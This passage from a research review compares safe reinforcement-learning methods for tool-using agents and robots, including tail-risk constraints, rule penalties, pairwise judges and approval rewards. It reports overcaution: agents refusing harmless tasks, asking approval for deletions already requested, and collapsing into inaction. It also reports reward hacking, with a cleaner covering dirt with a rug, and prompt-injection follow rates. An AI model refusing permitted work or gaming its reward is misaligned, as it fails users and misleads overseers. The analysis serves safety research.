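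The CVaR version also had a lower average cost than Safe RLHF in its worst 10% of answers, but a higher average cost overall. This trade-off is expected when training focuses on the tail (the most costly cases). The CVaR version was also somewhat less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, an AI judge preferred the CVaR version for harmlessness in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. The difference is small given how much the results varied between training runs.

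So weighting the worst answers probably helps in practice, even though the constraint doesn't guarantee dominance.

### Simulated robots and their worst runs

The most direct evidence on whether training can control the worst runs comes from Tetteh and Fleming, who tested simulated robots, not language-model agents. The robots had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards in the navigation tasks, and move without exceeding a speed limit in the locomotion tasks. Each violation added to the cost of the episode, which lasted up to 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 25. Tetteh and Fleming called a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes was also at or below 25.

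They first tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost. Three of these (SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian) each combine a widely used training method with a Lagrange multiplier, while CPO and FOCOPS build the limit into each policy update in other ways. They tested all five on one navigation task and some on two others, running each trained policy for 100 episodes.

| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Worst 10% | Worst 10% as a multiple of the budget |
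|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
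| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of these results is tail-safe. Only CPO's is safe on average but unsafe in the tail, as the paper's title describes. The other eight also exceed the average budget, so they mainly show that the algorithms failed to meet their own limit.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint:

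- **Feasibility gating** trains the robot to seek reward only in states from which it should be able to avoid violations.
- **Budget as state** tells the robot how much of its budget is left and replaces the reward with a penalty once it has overspent.
- **A tail-driven multiplier** raises the price on harm according to the worst recent episodes instead of the average.
- **A tail-aware cost model** predicts a range of possible costs for each action and penalises the upper part of that range.

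None of the 17 policies measured on PointGoal1, including one trained without any constraint, was tail-safe. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero while the worst 10% stayed above about 130. This is worse than the ordinary inaction trap, because the robots largely stopped achieving their goals and were still unsafe. Two of the four kinds failed in the same way on PointButton1.

Results were much better on locomotion tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tested their own method, OQ-SAC, which penalises the predicted worst costs and steers exploration towards actions that might be both rewarding and safe.

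| Task | OQ-SAC reward | OQ-SAC worst 10% | SAC-Lagrangian reward | SAC-Lagrangian worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on the first three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. On four navigation tasks, neither OQ-SAC nor the two standard algorithms tested with it were tail-safe.

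The success on locomotion didn't depend on measuring the tail. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised the average predicted cost was also tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Some standard algorithms trained with an average limit of 5 or 10 instead of 25 were too, though each had only one training run. This fits the arithmetic of CVaR, since when costs can't be negative, the average of the worst 10% is at most ten times the overall average. An overall average of 2.5 or less therefore guarantees that the average of the worst 10% is at most 25.

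Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. All of OQ-SAC's HalfCheetah episodes were safe, with a typical reward of about 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward, and on PointButton1 only 7% of episodes were both safe and highly rewarded. In a test on PointGoal1, the reward stayed near 27 with one, four and eight hazards, but the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were safe, yet the worst 10% had an average cost of 116.

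This explanation nearly restates the result, since a policy with high reward and a safe tail must have mostly safe, rewarding episodes. It also can't separate the effect of hazards from other differences between navigation and locomotion, as the researchers acknowledge. It does suggest asking whether an agent has a safe way to do its task well. On the disk task it does, because checking first is worth 9 of the available 10 units. An agent that couldn't inspect the files or ask the user might be in the same position as the navigation robots.

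### How many runs it takes to see a disaster

Violations were common in these robot tasks, so 100 episodes were enough to reveal them. A disaster with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode has about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 episodes. If it doesn't appear, the estimated average loss, failure rate and CVaR are all zero, whatever α the developer chose.

If each run independently has probability q of an accident, the probability of no accidents in n runs is (1 − q)^n. For a q of 1 in 10,000, this falls below 5% after about 30,000 runs, so a developer needs about that many runs without an accident to rule out that accident rate with 95% confidence. For other low accident rates, the number of runs needed at the same confidence level is about 3 divided by the rate.

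| Runs without an accident | Accident rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance that this many runs would include a 1-in-10,000 accident |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 | 1% |
| 3,888 (the size of Plaut's collection) | 1 in 1,300 | 32% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | Almost 100% |

If one accident occurs, the developer needs about 47,000 runs in total to reach the same conclusion. The runs also have to resemble real use. Repeating ToolEmu's 144 tasks about 208 times each would give 30,000 runs, but it would provide little evidence about disks unlike those in the benchmark. The developer also has to restart the count after further training, because the policy has changed.

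Focusing on the tail also makes training harder. Hou and colleagues note that the training signal from sampled CVaR can become noisier in proportion to 1/α. A batch needs 10,000 runs to include, on average, one run from the worst 0.01%.

A single preference scale has the same problem, even if every value on it is correct. In the disk task, when each deletion has a 1 in 5,000 risk of an accident, checking is better by 1 unit on average. But 82% of batches of 1,000 deletions contain no accident, and in those batches deleting at once looks better. In a batch with one accident, the average reward for deleting drops to 0, which makes deleting look much worse than it is.

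Developers can look for signs that examples are missing from the training data. Hou and colleagues train five cost models on different random selections of the data and discourage actions on which the models disagree. Disagreement was better at identifying a kind of situation when they had removed it from the training data than when they had removed the same amount of data without leaving such a gap. But if none of the data contains an accident, all five models may predict that deletion is harmless.

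### Simulated disasters and human judgement

A simulator can produce accidents much faster than ordinary use, especially if the developer separates how often dangerous situations arise from how often the agent mishandles them. Suppose 1 disk in 100 holds irreplaceable data that looks disposable, and the agent deletes such data 1 time in 100, so the overall risk is 1 in 10,000. If the developer simulates only the dangerous disks, about 300 runs without a deletion are enough to rule out a deletion rate of 1 in 100, instead of 30,000 runs on ordinary disks.

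The developer still needs to know how common dangerous disks are, and could find out by surveying real disks without deleting anything. If 1 in 20 disks is dangerous instead of 1 in 100, the same simulation results imply five times the risk.

Simulation only covers accidents somebody thought to include, and a staged accident may not resemble a real one. Hou and colleagues created rare disasters by adding a large cost whenever the robot's observations crossed a numerical threshold. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but the threshold doesn't correspond to a physical danger. An agent trained on similarly artificial disks might learn to recognise the simulator's file names instead of the signs of valuable data.

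People can judge how large a loss would be before it happens, for instance by comparing gambles, but their answers don't show how likely the loss is.

Experts could estimate the probability of a loss in each situation, and the developer could then penalise the agent for the risk it takes instead of the loss that follows. If an expert puts the risk of deleting a folder unchecked at 1 in 1,000, the agent gets a 10-unit penalty for every such deletion, whether or not the folder held anything valuable. This equals the average penalty it would get from real accidents, but learning that average to within about 1 unit from the accidents themselves would take around 100,000 runs. Developers can use this method with either a separate cost model or a single preference scale.

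The charge is only as accurate as the expert's risk estimate. If the expert puts the risk at 1 in 20,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, the charge is 0.5 units and the agent learns to delete immediately. It then loses 10 units per run on average, and the error may go unnoticed until the first accident.

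## What has been tried on agents that use tools

No published study appears to have trained the same tool-using agent once from pairwise comparisons and once with a separate cost model. Researchers have tested each design against a simpler baseline, on different tasks and mostly with small models. The closest to a direct comparison is an experiment in a simulated medical clinic, which compares a single reward against limits on harm but doesn't test training from pairwise comparisons.

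### Penalising the risky action itself

Li and Shi's method, RLVP, penalises an agent for taking a risky action, whether or not the action ends badly. A rule engine, an ordinary program that checks each action and the state just before it, applies the fixed penalty introduced earlier, here written λ. Training applies the penalty only to the words that made up the offending action. If an action meets a requirement, such as reading a file before changing it, the engine adds a credit. A separate reward for finishing the task covers the whole trajectory. Li and Shi rescale the two signals separately before adding them, so that the outcome reward doesn't outweigh the rarer penalties.

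A separate penalty also helps when every attempt at a task fails, because an attempt that used a destructive command still scores lower than one that didn't.

Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent types real shell commands inside an isolated container. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters, five times with the penalty and five times on outcomes alone:

| Average per episode | With the penalty | Outcome only |
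|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Rule violations | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by a factor of nearly six, and reduced activity alone doesn't explain the drop. The agent broke a rule about once for every 20 productive actions, while the agent trained on outcomes alone broke one for almost every productive action.

Both agents completed only about a tenth of the tasks, though, and the difference in success is well within the variation between runs. The result therefore can't show whether the penalty lowers success on tasks an agent can usually do. The easier system-administration and customer-service tasks provide some evidence on this, since violations fell close to zero and success stayed high. Even so, two violations in every three episodes would be far too many on a live server. Pine AI, where Li works, runs an assistant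 that makes phone calls for customers, but all the experiments used stand-in tasks.

On the disk task, a rule could apply a penalty λ to any deletion the agent makes without checking first. If this penalty replaces the actual loss in training and uses the same units as the reward, acting at once is worth 10 − λ and checking is worth 9. The agent then learns to check every time if λ is above 1 and to act every time if it is below 1. The correct penalty is the expected loss, 10,000q, so no fixed λ suits every level of risk. But as with a charge based on an expert's risk estimate, the agent can learn from the penalty before it has destroyed anything. The rule engine could also waive the penalty when a working backup exists, because it can inspect the state before the action.

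### The inaction trap

An agent that does nothing never breaks a rule, so penalising violations without rewarding the task can lead the agent to do nothing.

Li and Shi showed this collapse in theorem proving, where a program checks each step of a proof. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model three times with a penalty for every step that produced an error and no reward. Its success rate fell to about zero each time, because the surest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing. When they added a credit for progress, one run reached full success, but the other two still collapsed. Three other signals without a penalty kept the agent working in every run.

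They offer four rules for avoiding the trap:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the reward for finishing the task as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes tries the correct alternative during training, and that it can't earn the credit by gaming a proxy.

The fourth rule matters a lot for irreversible actions. In one test, an agent had to read an access-control file and request access before it could write to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write command reported success but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when its instructions contained the rule. Every method based only on rewards therefore failed, because training can't reward something that never happens. A single scripted demonstration raised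 success on new versions of the task to 100%. The disk task may also need a demonstration, because all 19 models in Plaut's tests typically acted at the first opportunity, and a credit for listing the files would have no effect on an agent that never lists them.

When Li and Shi kept the credits in place after the agent had learned the rules, its episodes grew longer and fussier, so they recommend phasing out both penalties and credits once compliance is high. I'd be reluctant to phase out a penalty on destructive commands, because the remaining outcome reward still favours shortcuts and a rare accident might not occur until long after training.

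Penalties can also lower success when they have little to do with the task. On a benchmark of airline customer service, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the agent to stop making risky calls. Rules based on the airline's policy prevented this, but the average reward late in training was 0.35, compared with 0.50 for training on outcomes alone. The policy rules could exclude forbidden changes to a booking, but not permitted changes that the customer didn't want.

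Li and Shi prefer hand-written rules to a learned judge of harm, and they compared the two on simulated consumer-service tasks. The judge was a copy of the agent's own model. It caught every violation, but about 6% of the actions it flagged were innocent. Training with the rules reduced violations to 0.38 per episode, while training with the judge left them at 0.94. The average success rate was 0.33 with the rules and 0 with the judge. The evidence on success is thin, because an average of 0.33 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.47, looks like one complete success and two complete failures. The experiment suggests that a few false alarms can undermine a penalty, though a larger cost model might do better than this judge, which had only 1.7 billion parameters.

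### Comparing whole trajectories

Agarwal and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for pairwise comparison in agents. In their method, MOSAIC, described in the first section, an AI judge compares four attempts in pairs, and its verdicts give each attempt a score from 0 to 3. The agent can write a short safety check before any action and can refuse the task with a special tool. Training used about 2,000 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, which contains harmful requests, harmless requests, and tasks with both a safe and an unsafe solution.

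They argue that comparisons need no absolute standard and waste less training data than coarse scores. If a judge scores trajectories one at a time and labels all four attempts "appropriate", the agent learns nothing from them. A judge that compares the attempts can still rank the one that based its answer on the user's files above one that relied on general knowledge.

The tests covered malicious requests and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in the user's message (direct) or in a tool's output (indirect). Each cell in the table gives the result before and after training:

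| Model | Harm score on malicious tasks | Harmless tasks refused | Direct injections followed | Indirect injections followed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |
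| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.02 → 0.03 | 34% → 39% | 31% → 26% | 30% → 18% | 84% → 79% |

Qwen2.5-7B became clearly safer. Its drop in completed tasks is probably due to chance, because six further training runs averaged 92%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking completed nearly twice as many harmless tasks, and its turns became about a quarter as long. Agarwal and colleagues always included a penalty for long turns in the reward, so the comparisons may not explain all of these gains.

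Phi-4 shows the weakness of a single preference scale. Before training, it refused 43% of harmless tasks. Training made it much more useful, but also more harmful and easier to attack. The judge combined "safer" and "more appropriate" into one verdict, so the reward included no requirement to keep safety at its starting level. With a separate harm score, the developer could have capped harm at its starting level.

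The six further runs of Qwen2.5-7B also varied, with harm scores from 0.03 to 0.15. They followed between 29% and 56% of direct injections, so one of the trained models was no better than the untrained one at resisting them. The other models had only one run each.

Most of these tests measure whether an agent obeys someone with bad intentions, not whether it destroys data by mistake. PrivacyLens comes closest to testing for irreversible accidents, because it checks whether an agent leaks private information while doing an ordinary task, and a leak can't be undone. Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 32% of runs before training and 26% after, and among its helpful responses the rate fell from 48% to 37%. Phi-4's rate fell from 38% to 32%, but mostly because it gave fewer helpful responses, among which the rate barely changed, from 42% to 41%.

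### What three points can express

The comparison score in MOSAIC has a maximum of 3, so a trajectory can lose at most 3 points for destroying a company's database. It can lose up to 2 for bad formatting.

What the agent learns about the disk task depends on how the judge ranks a careful run against a fast, harmless one. Suppose one run in a group checks first, the other three act at once, and the judge prefers fast, harmless runs. If no data is lost, the careful run scores 0. If one fast run destroys the data, the careful run beats it but loses to the other two, so it scores 1. That is still below the group's average of 1.5, so training makes checking less likely even though a third of the fast runs destroyed the data.

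If the judge instead treats any unchecked deletion as reckless, it always prefers the careful run, and the agent learns to check however small the risk. The judge reads the whole trajectory, including the agent's reasoning, so it could in principle weigh the risk in each case. But its instructions are not to assume an action is harmful unless it is "clearly and explicitly unsafe", and to favour helpful completion over refusal when in doubt, so it would probably accept deleting files from a disk because the user asked for more space.

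### Pairs compared with a yes-or-no score

Agarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that labelled each trajectory on its own as appropriate or inappropriate:

| Measure | Pairwise judge | Yes-or-no judge | Range over six more pairwise runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on malicious tasks | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.03–0.15 |
| Malicious tasks refused | 87% | 79% | 75–94% |
| Direct injections followed | 42% | 51% | 29–56% |
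| Indirect injections followed | 33% | 44% | 25–43% |
| Quality on harmless tasks not refused | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56–0.62 |

The pairwise judge did better on every row, but only the last two results for the yes-or-no judge fall outside the range of the extra runs, and the figure for indirect injections does so by only one point. Agarwal and colleagues note that both results also fall outside the 95% confidence interval of the pairwise runs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the interval describes the average of several runs, and two of the six pairwise runs also fall outside it for indirect injections.

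So comparisons probably work better than a yes-or-no label, at least on these two measures. The experiment doesn't test them against a finer score, such as a mark from 0 to 10, which would also separate most trajectories that a yes-or-no label treats as equal. It also doesn't test them against a cost model, since both judges gave a single verdict on safety and usefulness together.

Removing the written safety check made a larger difference. When Agarwal and colleagues did this but kept the pairwise judge, the agent refused 59% of malicious tasks instead of 87%. The agent's reasoning before it acts may therefore matter more than the kind of label it learns from.

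### A single reward and a limit in a simulated clinic

*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a clinic using 2,428 records of real visits to family doctors. The agent questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and tests, and then either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. Treating someone who needs a specialist can do permanent harm. In one case the untrained model found a rectal mass, diagnosed cancer and set out to treat it at the clinic.

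Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. One used a single combined reward, and the other used a constrained method with separate Lagrange multipliers for wrong final decisions and spending on tests.

| | Untrained | Single reward | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Needed referrals missed | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Unneeded referrals made | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |

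The constrained agent did better on all three measures, but the safety gain was tiny. It missed 82.1% of the 201 test patients who needed a referral, compared with 83.6% for the other agent, a difference of three people. Chen and colleagues say both rates are far from clinically acceptable.

A probable reason for the small gain is that the harm score ignored severity. It was 1 for any wrong final decision, so sending a healthy patient to a specialist counted as much as keeping a cancer patient at the clinic. Results for two larger, untrained models show that weighting errors by severity can change which model ranks higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 155 referrals and made 38 unneeded ones, while Kimi K2.6 missed 81 and made 204. Sonnet is better if every error counts equally, with 193 errors against 285, but Kimi is better if a missed referral is more than about 2.2 times as bad as an unneeded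 one.

### How rescaling can hide the size of a loss

Group-relative training can remove severity even from a perfect reward. After subtracting the group's average, developers often divide each score by the group's standard deviation, so that every group has the same spread. Consider again four runs of the disk task, one careful and three fast, and suppose the reward includes the true value of any lost data:

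| Outcome of the group | Careful run | Fast, harmless runs | Destructive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data lost | −1.73 | +0.58 | – |
| One run loses 100 units | +0.56 | +0.59 | −1.73 |
| One run loses 10,000 units | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A run that loses 10,000 units gets the same mark as one that loses 100. In a group without accidents, a careful run that delays the user by one unit gets that mark too. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, about 99.7% of these groups have no accident, so training pushes the agent to act at once, even though checking first is better by 9 units on average.

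Leaving out the division fixes this. Averaged over many groups, the careful run would then score 6.75 units above its group's average, and training would favour it. But updates would vary enormously in size, causing the same instability as large severity weights.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found a related problem with limits on harm. If a developer combines reward and costs before rescaling, raising the multiplier on one cost also changes the weight on the reward and on every other cost. They instead rescale each part separately and then combine them. Models trained this way followed the limits better in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task. Chen and colleagues used this method for their constrained agent.

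It still doesn't restore the size of a rare loss. In the disk example, the careful run would score −1.73 on reward in every group, but would gain 0.58 times the multiplier on cost only in the 0.3% of groups with an accident. The multiplier would have to reach about 1,000 before training favoured checking. A limit could eventually raise it that high, but Chen and colleagues capped theirs at 6 to keep training stable. That cap was reasonable in a clinic where errors were common, but it would be useless against a disaster that happens once in a thousand runs.

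### Rewarding an agent for asking first

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward design from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The agent should carry out benign requests at once, refuse malicious ones, and ask for approval before acting on sensitive ones, which are legitimate but could do damage. During training, a simulated user answers yes or no at random, and the agent has to obey the answer.

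The reward is either 1 or 0. For a sensitive request, the agent gets 1 if it asks and then follows the answer, and 0 otherwise. Badly formatted output also gets 0. As with OpenAI's safe-completions, the reward can't be negative, so wiping a database without asking scores the same as a formatting error.

The training greatly improved the behaviour it rewarded. On Sha and colleagues' own test of sensitive requests, a 7-billion-parameter model went from never asking to handling 98.9% of them correctly. A version trained against malicious tools as well as malicious users scored 97.3%.

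The effect on ordinary work is less clear. Sha and colleagues conclude that general performance doesn't degrade significantly, and on their own test of everyday tasks it rose from 56.0% to 92.5% for the smaller model with both kinds of training. On BFCL, a public benchmark of tool use, their figures show losses:

| Model | BFCL, before → after | BFCL-Live, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 95.3 → 91.3 | 75.2 → 54.7 |
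| 14 billion parameters | 95.5 → 67.3 | 74.8 → 42.2 |

The larger model lost about 30 points on both versions. The public benchmarks are better evidence, because Sha and colleagues wrote their own test to match the behaviour they were training.

### Robots and a cleaning agent

Most work on explicit limits for agents comes from robotics. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. They first searched for situations that provoked unsafe behaviour, then trained the models under limits on safety costs. They report improvements of 83.58% in safety and 3.85% in task performance over the best earlier method. Some of the improvement may come from the search for dangerous situations, which could help any training method.

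According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA gives each kind of safety cost its own budget. Developers of computer agents could copy this. Under a single budget, an agent that makes fewer trivial mistakes can make more permanent deletions without exceeding the limit. A separate budget for permanent deletions would prevent that.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises limits on average cost because they leave some violations in place or make robots too cautious. Its method estimates the states from which a robot can still stay safe. The robot pursues its task inside that region and concentrates on getting back to safety when it nears the edge. Across five benchmarks, the method cut total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. A similar idea failed to make the worst runs safe on Tetteh and Fleming's navigation robots, so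 the approach's success may depend heavily on the task. *SafeDojo* uses a model that predicts video of an action's consequences, so that training can penalise damage before the robot does it. None of this work compares limits with pairwise preferences.

In the last experiment, Osei (2026), *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, put a simulated cleaner in a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt. A sensor rewarded the cleaner for every cell that didn't look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug earned the same reward as removing it. Trained on the sensor alone, the cleaner covered two patches and put none in the bin. Osei then added a fixed penalty of 2 units for covering dirt, or for still carrying it at the end. The new cleaner covered no patches and put two in the bin. Both cleaners ended with a sensor reading of 23.

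Osei proves that in this grid the sensor's total always equals the dirt delivered plus the cost, so the cost is exactly the amount by which the sensor overcounted. This implies that the new cleaner was still carrying one patch when time ran out, although the paper describes its behaviour as free of abandonment. Apart from the change in penalty, the new cleaner also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning.

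### Excessive caution and requested deletions

Safety training can make an agent refuse work it should do. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 their safety instructions and refusal tool without further training. The models' refusal rate on malicious tasks rose from zero to 92% for GPT-4o and 91% for GPT-5, but GPT-4o also began to refuse 19% of harmless tasks and GPT-5 24%. We can't infer from these test results how OpenAI trained either model to treat destructive actions.

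The judge can add to the problem. In one training example, a user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy. One attempt refused and still scored 2 out of 3, more than two attempts that answered from general knowledge. Only the attempt that found and read a relevant file scored higher.

On the disk task, refusing is worth 0 and checking first is worth 9, so an agent that refuses loses almost all the value to the user. MOSAIC gives its agents little chance to learn the difference between refusing and asking. They can inspect files, but a final answer ends the run, so they can't ask the owner a question and then continue, as Ant Group's agents can.

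However, the Ant Group design can make an agent ask too often. In one of Sha and colleagues' examples, a system administrator tells the agent to remove the temporary files in a named cache folder. The trained agent calls this a "very sensitive and irreversible action" and asks for approval, even though the administrator has just given it by making the request. Sha and colleagues present this as correct behaviour.

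Suppose having to rebuild the cache counts as a loss of 100 units, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone still needs it. Deleting it without asking then has an expected loss of 0.1 units, while the delay from asking is a loss of 1 unit, ten times as much. Asking may also do harm later, because people who approve dozens of pointless requests are likely to stop reading them.

A user who asks an agent to delete something has given it permission, but may not know what will be lost. If the named folder turns out to contain last year's accounts, the agent should stop and tell the user. A reward function could penalise the agent for deleting something the user probably didn't expect to be there, with a small penalty for each question it asks. The designers would need to test the agent on safe deletions as well as dangerous ones, because an agent that always asks would pass any test made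 up only of dangerous deletions.
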